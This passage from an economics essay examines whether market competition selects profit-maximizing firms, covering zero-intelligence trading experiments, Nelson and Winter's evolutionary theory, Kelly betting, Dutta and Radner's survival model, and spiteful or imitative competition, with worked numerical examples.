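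The market was a double auction, in which buyers could post bids and sellers could post asking prices at any time, and a trade took place when a bid matched or exceeded an asking price. Each seller had a private cost for each unit, and each buyer had a private value, which was what the unit was worth to that buyer. Gode and Sunder's sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and their buyers bid a random price between zero and their value. These programs had no memory and did not learn, but they could never trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder also ran markets with human traders and markets with programs that picked random prices from the whole range, even if a trade would lose money.

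Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the total profit of all the traders as a percentage of the highest total possible. According to Duffy's *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (2006), efficiency averaged 78.3 percent for the random traders that could make losses, 98.7 percent for the random traders that could not, and 97.6 percent for people. Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's rules produce most of the efficiency, and that human motives and intelligence add little.

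The no-loss rule alone does not guarantee this, as an example in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) shows. Five buyers value a unit at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and five sellers have costs of $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1. Their total gain is largest, at $15, if the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. But if the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $7 seller, and so on, nobody makes a loss and the total gain is only $5.

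The auction makes such bad pairings unlikely. The $10 buyer bids $5 on average and the $2 buyer only $1. Only the highest bid counts at any moment, so the buyers who value the good most tend to trade early. The sellers with the lowest costs do too, for the same reason. The remaining traders then have few partners with whom they could trade without a loss.

### What the random traders lack

Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as a budget limit imposed by the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could enforce it. A buyer who values a unit at $60 may arrive with $100 in cash, and the organizers cannot know that a bid of $90 would break the rule. In their view the rule describes how the traders behave, and the gap between 78.3 and 98.7 percent shows that behavior matters. Tubaro agrees that these traders have some rationality,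 though much less than a maximizer. This seems right, and it narrows Gode and Sunder's conclusion without overturning it, since avoiding losses is much easier than finding the best price.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converge. In typical trading periods, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. Prices settle somewhat toward the end of each period because the units with the most to gain have already traded, but the swings begin again in the next period. A model with simple learning had a standard deviation of 1.74, close to the figure for people.

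Even the high efficiency depends on details of the auction. Gode and Sunder canceled all outstanding bids and asks after every trade, which gave the traders many chances to draw a better price. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated markets of 200 random traders and found that average efficiency was 91.0 percent with this rule and 49.7 percent without it.

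Duffy describes other markets in which people do much better than random traders. In one, sellers pay a large cost if they decide to trade, so they have to guess whether enough customers will be left for them. People lose efficiency too, but random traders lose far more. In another, the experimenters replace each unit as soon as it trades, so the best units never leave the market. Prices still become stable when people trade, but keep wandering when the traders are random.

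Sometimes the random traders predict human behavior better than the standard theory does. A price ceiling above the equilibrium price should make no difference to maximizers, but in experiments with people it lowers prices. It also lowers prices among random traders, because it cuts off the top of the range from which they draw. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that random traders reproduced five of the seven effects of such price limits found in earlier experiments. The effect on prices disappears if experimenters introduce the limit after people have settled on a price, which suggests that the effect comes from traders who have not yet learned the market.

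None of this is evidence for Friedman's claim about selection. No trader in Gode and Sunder's market goes bankrupt, grows or copies another, and the market is efficient from the start. High efficiency also doesn't mean that each trader does well. If Tubaro's $10 buyer pays the $1 seller $9 instead of $2, the total gain is still $9, but the buyer's share falls from $8 to $1. The results for Becker's shoppers and these traders support an as-if claim about markets, but leave open whether any single firm chooses the most profitable price. Sunder accepts this but still defends the theory of competitive equilibrium, arguing that market outcomes depend little on how well individuals choose.

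### Defenders today

The selection argument still appears in disputes over regulation. Some behavioral economists want governments to correct the results of systematic errors of judgment, such as overoptimism. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, reply that a firm can act rationally even if everyone in it is irrational. They argue that firms that make fewer errors should outcompete the rest, and that the survivors may owe their success to features that look wasteful. For instance, several layers of approval may catch the mistakes of overoptimistic managers, in which case a regulator who removed those layers would make the firm's decisions worse. Manne and Zywicki conclude that regulators should first find out whether firms have already dealt with a bias, and that a firm's mere existence is some evidence that it is more efficient than the firms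 that failed.

A firm's survival is some evidence that it maximizes profit, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much competition the firm has faced. At a rent of $60, for example, even the worst of the six desk workshops survives. Survival is even weaker evidence that a particular practice raises profit, because a firm with an excellent product can keep a useless committee for decades.

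Selection among firms also does little to correct their customers' errors. *Irrationality proofness* (2013) gives formal conditions under which production stays fully efficient even though some firms are irrational. The rational firms together must be able to make everything the irrational ones can, and they must be able to expand, within limits, without becoming less productive. Consumers face no such competitive pressure and can go on making the same mistakes. If a gym profits from customers who overestimate how often they will go, competition gives it no reason to correct them.

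Other recent versions differ in how much they claim. Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) repeats Alchian's argument that a wage rise favors firms that use less labor. The argument requires firms to differ in how much labor they use, but none has to be near the optimum.

Murray goes further and applies the argument to housing. He argues that the market will select patient landowners, whether or not they understand the value of waiting before they build, so an economist can represent a market of irrational owners by a single rational one. But Murray also says that the survivors are those who have predicted the future correctly, "or well enough to survive". Owners who predict only well enough to survive may build years earlier or later than the rational owner in his model.

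## Winter and Nelson: what selection needs to produce maximizers

Friedman wrote that firms that act like maximizers will prosper and expand, but he did not say what a market has to be like for this to happen. Sidney Winter began working on that question in 1959 as a doctoral student at Yale. *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964) uses simple models of an industry in which firms follow set rules and compete for profit. Winter wanted to find out whether the market could force firms to behave in certain ways, not to describe real firms. He mostly chose the firms' rules for mathematical convenience, as he recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016). He found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had never mentioned.

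### What Friedman left unstated

Friedman had said that a firm's behavior might come from habit, chance or anything else. Winter saw that habit and chance lead to very different results. Suppose each desk workshop picks one of the six prices at random every year. Those that pick $70 earn the most and expand, but they are no more likely than the others to pick it again the next year. The price of a desk still averages $75, however much those workshops have grown. If each workshop instead keeps the price it inherited, the $70 workshops gain a larger share of the business each year. Selection can therefore improve an industry only if firms keep their rules long enough for small differences in growth to add up.

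Some firm also has to be using the best rule. As the bidding for sites showed, if nobody has tried charging $70, the workshops that charge $60 and $80 survive competition. A firm can also charge the right price without having a maximizing rule. A workshop that always charges $70 earns as much as a maximizer while a desk costs $30 to make. If the cost rises to $50, the maximizer switches to $80, but the other workshop still charges $70.

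Profit also does not always turn into growth. A firm that earns 12 percent on capital and pays half of it to its owner will expand by 6 percent a year, and a rival that earns 9 percent and reinvests everything will outgrow it. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016) give another reason in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*. A growing firm may have to offer higher wages to attract workers, which raises its costs, so the firm with the lowest costs need not grow fastest.

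New firms can also undo the sorting. Entry helps selection if the newcomers copy the best firms or bring better ideas. But if most of them start with the poor rules that the market has been eliminating, those rules will never disappear, even if no firm that uses them lasts long.

### The arithmetic of weak selection

Economists often model this kind of sorting with the replicator dynamic, in which a rule's share of the industry grows in proportion to how far its performance exceeds the average. Holm and colleagues write it in this form:

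s′ = s × W / W̄

Here s is the share of the industry's capital that uses the rule this year, and s′ is its share next year. W is the factor by which that capital grows, and W̄ is the industry's average growth factor, weighted by share.

Suppose that a better rule starts with 1 percent of capital and that its users grow by 10 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 8 percent. The average growth factor is then 1.0802, so after a year the better rule's share is 0.01 × 1.10 / 1.0802, or about 1.018 percent. To find how long it needs to reach half, it is easier to follow the ratio of better to worse capital. This ratio starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.10/1.08 each year, so it reaches 1 after

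t = ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.08) ≈ 250 years

| Years | Share of capital using the better rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 200 | 28% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 300 | 71% |
| 500 | 99% |

For the first century, an observer would hardly notice that selection was happening. The reason is what Holm and colleagues call the Fisher principle, after the statistician whose methods Alchian had studied. In a constant environment, average behavior changes faster when behavior varies more. When 99 percent of capital uses the worse rule, the better rule's share grows by less than 0.02 percentage points a year. Once each rule has half the capital, that share grows by almost half a point a year, about 25 times as fast.

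The time required depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If the worse rule lost money and its users shrank by 10 percent a year, the better rule would need only about 23 years to go from 1 percent to half. So selection can remove loss-making rules within a generation, but the better of two profitable rules can take centuries to spread. Alchian's test concerns the first process, while Friedman's conclusion requires both. The gaps in real industries have to be measured, but few products or technologies last 250 years, and the best rule may change before it has spread.

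Even a small flow of new firms can stop such a slow process. For example, newcomers might account for 2 percent of the industry's capital each year, with 99 percent of that capital in firms that use the worse rule. At the same growth rates of 10 and 8 percent, the better rule's share would then level off at about 6.5 percent, even though its users outgrow their rivals every year.

### Firms that search when results disappoint

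So far the workshops have kept their rules whatever happened, but real managers do change course, often when something goes wrong. The social scientist Herbert Simon called a related habit satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough and stopping once one turns up. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, modeled a competitive industry of satisficing firms. Each firm keeps its rule if its results are satisfactory and looks for another if they are disappointing.

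This makes Friedman's conclusion easier to reach in one way, because the best rule no longer has to be in use at the start. But firms may stop searching too soon. Suppose every workshop makes desks at a full cost of $35 each, including a normal return on its capital, and competition has brought the price down to $35. Another method would reduce the cost to $30. Since all the workshops are earning a normal return, none is disappointed, so none looks for it. The industry can stay like this indefinitely, much as the firms in Garcia Gojon's model repeat the first choice that doesn't lose money.

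Winter's solution was the "innovating remnant", a few firms that keep trying new rules even when they are doing well. If one of them finds the $30 method, it makes an extra $5 on every desk and expands. Its expansion pushes the price below $35, so the other workshops lose money and start searching too. Some find the cheaper method and the rest shrink. Winter proved that, given his assumptions, an industry with such a remnant ends up in the textbook competitive equilibrium.

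The proof partly answers Penrose, who had asked where intense competition would come from if firms acted at random. A few innovators can supply it, because their success makes other firms' results disappointing. The outcome then depends on those few firms. If each innovator has a 1 in 200 chance per year of finding the $30 method, finding it will take 200 years on average in an industry with one innovator and about 20 in an industry with ten. An economist who knows only that the industry will eventually reach the method cannot tell whether it already has.

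### Routines, search and investment

While Winter was working on markets, researchers at Carnegie were studying how large companies make decisions. They found that managers set output, prices and the mix of inputs mainly by standard operating procedures, without working out the best choice in each case. In 1963 two of the researchers, Richard Cyert and James March, published a theory of the firm based on these observations. Winter reviewed the book for the *American Economic Review* and saw that it complemented his own work. The Carnegie researchers had a realistic account of firms but little to say about markets, which Winter had modeled using unrealistic firms.

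He combined the two with Richard Nelson, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, where Alchian had also worked. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) assumed that firms seek profit but not that they maximize it. In their theory, firms' routines persist. A routine is a regular way of doing things, such as a pricing rule or a hiring procedure. Routines last partly because they rest on habits and skills that employees have learned through practice and often cannot put into words. They also last because changing them can cause conflict. Nelson and Winter compared a routine to a truce, since a manager who changes how two departments divide their work may restart an old quarrel.

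Firms find new routines by searching. A firm in difficulty usually looks for changes close to what it already does, or copies a competitor. Selection then happens through investment, because profitable firms add capacity and run it with their existing routines, while unprofitable firms contract.

But the market rewards or punishes the firm as a whole, not each routine separately. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) makes the related point that firms receive profits and losses, but the people in them generally receive only what the firm's accounts and incentive schemes pass on. A workshop with an excellent design and a wasteful purchasing department may grow, and the waste will grow with it. To remove the waste, the owner has to work out which part of the business is responsible for which part of the result.

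Nelson and Winter used this theory to divide an industry's response to a change in prices into three parts. First, after a wage rise, a workshop that prices at full cost follows its usual rule, so it charges more and sells fewer desks. Second, some workshops look for methods that need less labor. Third, workshops that already use less labor grow relative to the others, as in Alchian's example. All three effects can reduce employment, so the theory often predicts the same direction of change as the textbook.

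Satisficing also better explains the most common answer to Lester's questionnaire, that companies responded to higher costs by becoming more efficient. A satisficing firm would have had no reason to look for those savings until higher costs made its results disappointing.

Much of the book consists of computer simulations. In one model of economic growth, firms kept their techniques as long as they earned at least 16 percent on their capital, and searched for others if they earned less. Nelson and Winter compared the results with figures for the American economy from 1909 to 1949 and found broadly similar trends in output per worker, capital per worker and wages. A standard production function, the formula economists use to relate output to labor and capital, also fitted the simulated totals well, although no firm in the model chose the best point on such a function. A good fit to national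 totals is therefore poor evidence that real firms maximize. It doesn't show that Nelson and Winter's account is right either, since they could adjust their model's settings.

Other simulations modeled industries where firms compete by innovating. Successful firms had higher productivity and profits, which made further success more likely, so even an industry that began with many equal firms tended to become concentrated. This tendency was weaker when firms put their effort into imitation and stronger when technology advanced quickly. A firm's size in such an industry reflects past luck as well as the quality of its current routines, so it is risky to infer, as Friedman's argument encourages economists to do, that the firms that have grown are now making the best choices.

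### When the textbook equilibrium returns

Nelson and Winter's theory does lead to the textbook equilibrium in a special case. Suppose that each workshop i can make any number of desks at the same full cost, cᵢ, which again includes a normal return on capital. All the workshops sell at the market price P, and each grows or shrinks according to its profit per desk:

growth rate of workshop i = k (P − cᵢ)

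Here k is a positive constant. The workshops all stop growing or shrinking only when P equals cᵢ for every workshop still in business, so the survivors must all have the same cost. It must be the lowest cost in the industry, because any workshop with a lower one would still be growing. The price therefore equals the lowest cost and no workshop earns more than a normal return, as the textbook predicts for a competitive industry of maximizers.

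The result depends on nearly every assumption in the setup. Cost per unit must not depend on a workshop's size, or a large workshop with a poor method might undercut a small one with a good method. Demand and technology must stay the same long enough for selection to work, and workshops must keep their methods, reinvest what they earn and shrink when they lose money. The cheapest method must already be in use, or someone must be willing to look for it while everyone is breaking even. New workshops must not keep bringing back the expensive methods.

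The ranking of methods must also stay the same as prices change, since a method that uses little labor may be the cheapest only while wages are high. The economists Blume and Easley later analyzed a model similar to Nelson and Winter's, in which firms fund their growth from retained earnings, and found that the industry may not end up in competitive equilibrium even when only profit maximizers survive.

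Friedman's conclusion can be proved, but only for particular markets. In *Competition and Selection*, Winter (2008) treats the claim that a firm must maximize profit to survive as an informal summary of theorems of this kind, each of which needs strong assumptions. He thinks models centered on innovation clearly describe the actual economy much better than static equilibrium models. This seems right for computers or drugs, where the best method changes every few years, but less obviously so for a trade like desk-making, where many small firms may have used much the same methods for decades.

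### Do routines work like genes?

Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes, and economists have argued ever since about how seriously to take the comparison. Some treat routines as true replicators, copied from one carrier to the next, with firms as the carriers. Others think evolutionary theories of the firm go wrong by emphasizing copying, because a firm can deliberately change its routines and an organism can't change its genes. Nelson and Winter accepted this difference. Their theory is partly Lamarckian, because firms in trouble look for new routines and keep the ones they find, much as the French naturalist Lamarck thought organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

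There is good evidence that routines persist inside a firm. Winter draws on a 1994 experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, in which pairs of people repeatedly played a cooperative game. The pairs got faster with practice, but their speed depended on how a problem was presented and not just on its logical structure. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that organizations store routines as procedural memory, the kind that lets a person ride a bicycle. Such memory is durable but hard to pass on. A company's manual describes the official procedure, which may differ a good deal from what its employees do, so a rival that obtained the manual would still not have the routine.

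The larger the gap in growth between two rules, the less faithful the copying needs to be for selection to work. In the 250-year example, capital grows by 10 percent a year under the better rule and 8 percent under the worse one. The better rule cannot spread if more than about 1.8 percent of its capital reverts to the worse rule each year. If established workshops never revert and errors happen only when a business sets up new capacity, the better rule can still spread with up to one error in every five attempts.

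This makes the comparison with genes less important than it looks. Selection can work on routines that are copied less exactly than DNA, provided that firms lose them more slowly than selection spreads them. Deliberate changes to routines are harder to account for because they may be improvements. If managers can usually tell what would work better, an industry may improve quickly with very little selection. But then the improvement comes from the managers' judgment, which the selection argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

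Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss raised a different objection in 2005, that researchers were treating routines as organization-level things without explaining how they arise from the people in the organization. Winter agrees that this needs more work but does not accept that the explanation must begin with individuals who optimize. He would begin with people's habits and skills, which fit together into a larger performance because each person's action is the cue for someone else's. On this account, a company can be very good at something that no employee could do, or even describe, alone.

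### What would count as maximizing?

Economists on both sides had mostly assumed they knew what a maximizing firm would look like. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) reexamined Winter's conditions using newer evolutionary theory. He also argued that what counts as rational or maximizing behavior when firms are subject to selection is neither obvious nor simple.

One difficulty is choosing the period over which to count profit. Suppose one workshop earns $100 a week and trains nobody, while another earns $80 a week because it is training apprentices who will raise its profit to $130 a week in five years. Either could be the maximizer, depending on how much its owner values later profit. Selection has no fixed time horizon either. If a slump comes in the second year, the workshop that trains nobody is likelier to survive because it has more cash. If business stays good for a decade,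 the workshop that trained apprentices will probably be larger.

Maximizing profit also requires a definite list of available actions from which to choose the best. Winter had raised this problem in a 1967 talk, reissued as *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (2004). Textbook theory divides methods of production into those a firm knows perfectly and those it doesn't know at all. In practice, he said, knowledge varies by degree, from what the staff could carry out tomorrow if ordered to, to what the firm could only vaguely suggest to its research department. He compared a firm to a cook, who may have all the ingredients for a baked Alaska and still not be able to make one. In his 2016 essay Winter calls this the deep problem with profit maximization, more serious than any doubt about motives. Firms have to discover or invent many of their options, and where they look depends on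 what they already know.

Winter allows that economists can sometimes assume maximization, but he distinguishes a good engineering approximation from a good theory. Friedman's formula for falling bodies is accurate enough for a ball dropped from a roof, but that does not make it a good general theory of how things fall. He thinks economists should be able to use a good theory of the firm to work out when they can safely treat firms as profit maximizers.

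He also thinks that economists credit the assumption with successes that rival theories share. Nobody expects to find many hundred-dollar bills lying on the sidewalk, whether or not people maximize, so their absence is no reason to prefer one theory to another. Becker's random shoppers illustrate the same problem, because they too buy less bread when its price rises.

The essay gives some indications of when the assumption is reasonable, but no list of cases. Winter allows that careful calculation of gains and losses plays some part in financial markets. He is much more doubtful about everyday decisions on prices and output in large companies. The desire for profit is probably strongest among top managers, who leave most of those decisions to established procedures, often sensibly, because they have more important things to do. These procedures can handle a range of familiar variation but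 may serve the firm badly outside it. An economist might therefore be justified in treating a workshop as a maximizer when it prices a familiar desk in a crowded market where mispricing soon leads to losses, but not when it prices a product nobody has sold before.

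## Does survival go to the firm with the highest expected profit?

Winter's conditions concern whether a market can find and spread the most profitable rule. But when profits are uncertain, or firms can affect each other's profits, the rule that spreads may not have the highest expected profit.

### When the average grows and the typical firm shrinks

Suppose a workshop puts all its capital at risk every year, and each year its capital is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so its expected capital grows by 5 percent a year. But a good year and a bad year together multiply its capital by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 percent a year. After a century, the average across all such workshops would be about 131 times the starting capital, because a few would have had far more good years than bad. The typical workshop would have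 about half of 1 percent of what it started with, and only about one in seven would have grown.

The owner can avoid this by risking less. If the workshop risks a share f of its capital each year and keeps the rest in cash, its capital typically changes each year by the factor

√((1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f))

This is highest when f is one quarter. The table shows capital after 100 years for a workshop that starts with $1.

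| Share at risk each year | Average capital | Typical capital |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $3.46 | $1.86 |
| 50% | $11.81 | $1.00 |
| 75% | $39.70 | $0.15 |
| 100% | $131.50 | $0.005 |

An owner who maximizes expected capital risks everything. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to risk the share that maximizes the expected growth rate, in this case a quarter. Given enough time, a workshop that follows the rule will almost certainly end up larger than one that risks everything.

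Whether the Kelly rule takes over an industry depends on how much the firms' good and bad years coincide. If thousands of workshops risk everything and their good years are independent, their total capital will still grow by about 5 percent a year for a few decades, though a few of them will hold most of it. But if they all have the same good and bad years, their total capital will shrink.

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle 2015) models an extreme case of shared luck. Every firm chooses between two technologies each year, and those that pick the worse one go out of business. If technology A is better in 90 percent of years, all the firms that maximize expected profit choose A, and all of them fail in A's first bad year, which comes after ten years on average. Among firms that choose by tossing a coin, about half survive each year, whichever technology is better. But Kuhle's conclusion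 that some of these firms always survive requires an unlimited number of them. After ten years, only about one of a thousand coin-tossing firms would remain, while a thousand maximizers would have a 35 percent chance of all still being in business.

### Investors who bet like Kelly

The odds in a financial market depend on prices, which change with what investors buy. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, summarize their 1992 result that the market still selects investors by the expected growth rate of their share of total wealth. An investor with a higher rate than everyone else eventually holds all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if nobody else were trading.

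Suppose one security pays $1 after a boom and another pays $1 after a slump. Each costs 50 cents, and 60 percent of years are booms. An investor who maximizes expected wealth puts everything into the boom security, which has an expected return of 20 percent a year, and loses everything in the first slump. An investor who follows the Kelly rule puts 60 percent into the boom security and 40 percent into the other. The expected return is then only 4 percent a year, and long-run growth is about 2 percent a year, but the investor loses only a fifth of their wealth in a slump.

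In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, the winning investor divides savings in proportion to the true probabilities and saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else. That investor is rational in the economist's sense, but so are many investors with other attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley showed that the market can eliminate some of these rational investors while others survive whose rules make no sense as rational choices.

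The selection argument is stronger if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, proved that if investors are equally patient, the survivors in such markets are those with correct beliefs. An investor who wrongly thinks slumps are rare sells claims on slumps too cheaply and keeps losing wealth to people who know better. Attitudes to risk no longer affect survival, because investors in these models also choose how much to save, and saving more can make up for a portfolio that grows slowly.

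Without complete markets, correct beliefs may not be enough for an investor to survive. If optimists push up stock prices, a rational investor may spend more now and save less. That is the right choice at those prices, but it can reduce the investor's share of wealth to zero.

### Why a profit-maximizing firm eventually fails

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) found a related problem for firms. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around a positive average, adding to its capital reserve in good years and draining it in bad ones. The owner decides how much to pay out to investors, and the firm fails if the reserve reaches zero.

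Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of these payouts, discounted at the market interest rate. They reject expected discounted earnings as the definition because a firm would maximize those by never paying its investors anything.

When the reserve is low, an extra dollar in it is worth more than a dollar to investors, because it makes failure less likely. As the reserve grows, this protection becomes less valuable until, at some level b*, an extra dollar in it is worth exactly a dollar. A profit-maximizing owner therefore pays out nothing while the reserve is below b* and pays out any excess over b*.

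So the reserve never exceeds b*. Each time it reaches that level, there is some chance that a run of losses will empty it before it recovers. The firm faces this chance, however small, repeatedly. Dutta and Radner proved that the firm fails with probability one and that the expected time to failure is finite.

A more cautious owner might pay out a fixed amount w each year, less than the firm's average earnings m. The reserve then tends to grow, so later losses become less and less dangerous. If the firm starts with a reserve of y and its earnings have a variance of s per year, its chance of surviving forever is

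1 − e^(−2(m − w)y / s)

Suppose a workshop earns $5,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Dutta and Radner's formulas then give a b* of about $41,900. The table compares four policies for a workshop that starts with that reserve.

| Payout policy | Chance of surviving forever | Value to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $41,900 | 0% | $100,000 |
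| $4,000 a year | 57% | $66,900 |
| $2,500 a year | 88% | $46,800 |
| Nothing | 98% | $0 |

The profit-maximizing workshop lasts 121 years on average, so it may well outlive the demand for its desks. Luck can keep other firms going as long. If the standard deviation were $20,000, the workshop would last only 26 years on average, even with a larger reserve of about $72,000. The result therefore matters most for firms with volatile earnings.

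Dutta and Radner also let owners choose how risky the business is. A profit-maximizing owner is very cautious when the reserve is nearly empty, but chooses the option with the highest average earnings when the reserve reaches b*, even if that option is also the riskiest. The firm still fails despite the owner's caution at low reserves.

### Would anyone finance the cautious firm?

Investors would rather have the policy worth $100,000, so competition for their money might prevent cautious firms from ever starting. Dutta and Radner found that whether it does depends on how much firms differ. Suppose the best firm could offer investors $1.50 in expected payouts for every dollar invested, while other firms offer only $1.20. Its owner can match the $1.20 and keep the other 30 cents in the business as protection against losses. The market rate will rise to $1.50, forcing every owner to maximize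 profit, only if there are enough equally good firms to absorb all the available money.

Copying can have the same effect, but only if anyone can reproduce the best business instantly and without limit. If copying takes even a little time, some firms will have an advantage in the meantime and can survive even if their owners are cautious.

New firms do not change the conclusion either. Suppose some of the firms that enter each year maximize profit and others are cautious enough to have a chance of lasting forever. The number of permanent survivors keeps rising, while the maximizers fail about as fast as new ones enter. After a long time, almost no firms in the market are maximizers.

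But this is a count of firms, and an economist may care more about how much they produce. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which cautious firms become the great majority while the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth. Assuming profit maximization might then predict total output well but predict what most firms do badly.

The most obvious defense of the selection argument is that investors can rescue a firm that runs out of cash. If the workshop's future payouts are worth far more than the cost of refinancing it, somebody should put in more money. Dutta and Radner accept that repeated rescues could keep a profit-maximizing firm alive indefinitely. They reply that refinancing may cost more each time, until scrapping the firm makes more sense. Rising costs are plausible when lenders have lost patience, but they are an extra assumption, and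 without it the maximizer need not disappear.

Takeovers are a bigger threat to the cautious firm. If the workshop above earns an average of $5,000 a year and pays out $4,000, its reserve grows by an average of $1,000 a year. After a century it may have well over $100,000 in idle cash, and a buyer could take control and pay most of it out. Dutta and Radner did not include takeovers in their model. They argue that legal costs and the loss of experienced managers could make a takeover unprofitable, and that even a serious takeover threat might only limit how much cash a firm holds. Their result is therefore more convincing for privately owned firms than for companies whose shares anyone can buy.

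### Hurting a rival more than oneself

A firm can also outlast its rivals by making them worse off. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that such a firm can outlast profit maximizers when firms are large enough to affect the market price.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price in dollars is 12 minus their total output. If both produce 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. Neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one of them produces 6 instead, the price falls to $2. That firm's profit falls to $12, but its rival's falls further, to $8.

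Schaffer called this "spiteful" behavior. The firm reduces its own chance of survival, but reduces its rival's even more. Both firms would still pass Alchian's test, since both make money. Spite helps only if survival depends on doing better than a rival, for instance because investors move their money to whichever firm is more profitable.

If each firm tries to maximize its lead over the other, both end up producing 6 units. The price falls to zero and neither earns anything. A firm that went back to 4 would earn $8, but it would fall behind its rival, which would earn $12.

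The effect weakens when more firms are part of the comparison. In an earlier paper, *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) had shown that spite pays most in small populations. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, applies this to an economy with N firms divided into separate markets of n firms each. If a firm's survival depends on how its profit compares with the average of all the others, selection leads to a margin of

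(P − MC) / P = (1 / ne) × (N − n) / (N − 1)

Here e is the percentage by which total market sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The first factor is the margin that profit-maximizing firms would charge. The second, the effect of spite, approaches 1 as N grows. The table applies the formula to two-firm markets like the one above.

| Firms in the comparison | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
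|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | $3 | $13.50 |
| 10 | 4.15 | $3.69 | $15.34 |
| 100 | 4.01 | $3.97 | $15.95 |

With four firms, the one that produces 6 units still earns $12. It reduces its neighbor's profit to $8, but the two firms in the other market earn $16 each, so the other three firms average $13.33, more than it earns.

Spite also matters less when there are more rivals in a market. With ten firms facing the same demand, each would produce 1.09 units to maximize its own profit or 1.2 to maximize its lead over the rest, so the two goals lead to almost the same behavior.

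Ireland adds that a spiteful firm has to stay solvent. Suppose each of the two firms also has a fixed cost of $10. If both produce 5 units, the price is $2 and they break even. A firm that raised its output to 6 would still do better than its rival, but it would lose $4, and other firms are unlikely to copy a firm that is going bankrupt. Spiteful competition therefore stops at 5 units each.

### Copying whichever firm earns the most

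Alchian expected firms to copy successful rivals, and copying can produce the same outcome as spite even if no firm wants to hurt another. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, studied a group of firms that imitate success and occasionally experiment. He proved that in the long run they all produce the output they would choose if they maximized profit and believed they could not affect the price.

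In the example with two firms, both start at 4 units and earn $16. One tries 5, which lowers the price to $3. It earns $15 and its rival $12, so the rival copies it, and both then earn $10. If one then tries 6, it earns $6 and the other earns $5. The other copies it, and both then earn nothing. At every step, the firm with the higher output looks more successful because it sells more at the same price.

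The price equals marginal cost, as if the industry were made up of many small profit-maximizing firms. But neither firm acts as if it maximizes profit, since either could earn $9 by cutting its output to 3 while the other stayed at 6.

A better memory can prevent this decline. A firm that remembers earning $16 with an output of 4 has no reason to copy a rival now earning $15. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Alós-Ferrer (2001) found that if imitating firms remember even one earlier period, they may settle anywhere between the two outputs, here 4 and 6.

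Small differences in cost also undermine the proof. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) gives one firm slightly lower fixed costs than the others. That firm can change its output a little in either direction and still be the most profitable, so the others copy it even when the change was a mistake. In the long run, the firms may all end up at the same output, which could be at any level.

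They tested this with 45 students in groups of three. In each of 60 rounds, every student chose an output between 20 and 40 and then saw what the other two had chosen and earned. In the profit-maximizing equilibrium, each player produced 30. If all three produced 40, the price was zero. In eight of the 15 groups, one player received a fixed bonus every round, equivalent to having lower fixed costs.

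The bonus made no significant difference. Average output was 34.1 without it and 34.7 with it, and the most common choice in both cases was 40. Profits were about 40 percent below the equilibrium level. The experimenters had not told the students how their payoffs depended on output, so the students had little information except each other's results. Managers who know their customers might rely less on copying, but Apesteguia and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which information about rivals made competition fiercer even when players knew enough to work out their best response.

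### Hiring a manager who wants something else

The firm that produced 6 units earned less than it would have by producing 4, because its rival did not react. If the rival does react, a firm can increase its profit by aiming for something other than profit.

Suppose one firm's owner hires a manager who treats each unit sold as worth an extra $3. The rival knows this and expects the manager to sell aggressively, so it cuts its own output. In equilibrium the first firm produces 6 units and the rival 3, at a price of $3. The first firm earns $18, more than the $16 it would earn under a manager who cared only about profit. The owner might not have achieved this by announcing that the firm would produce 6 units, because the rival would know that a profit-maximizing firm would want to go back on the announcement.

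Ireland describes a 1984 model by John Vickers in which every owner can do this. If both owners in the example choose the manager who is best for them given the other's choice, each manager values a sale at an extra $2.40. Both firms produce 4.8 units and earn $11.52, less than if neither owner had done this. But if only one owner switched back to a profit-maximizing manager, that owner would earn just $10.24.

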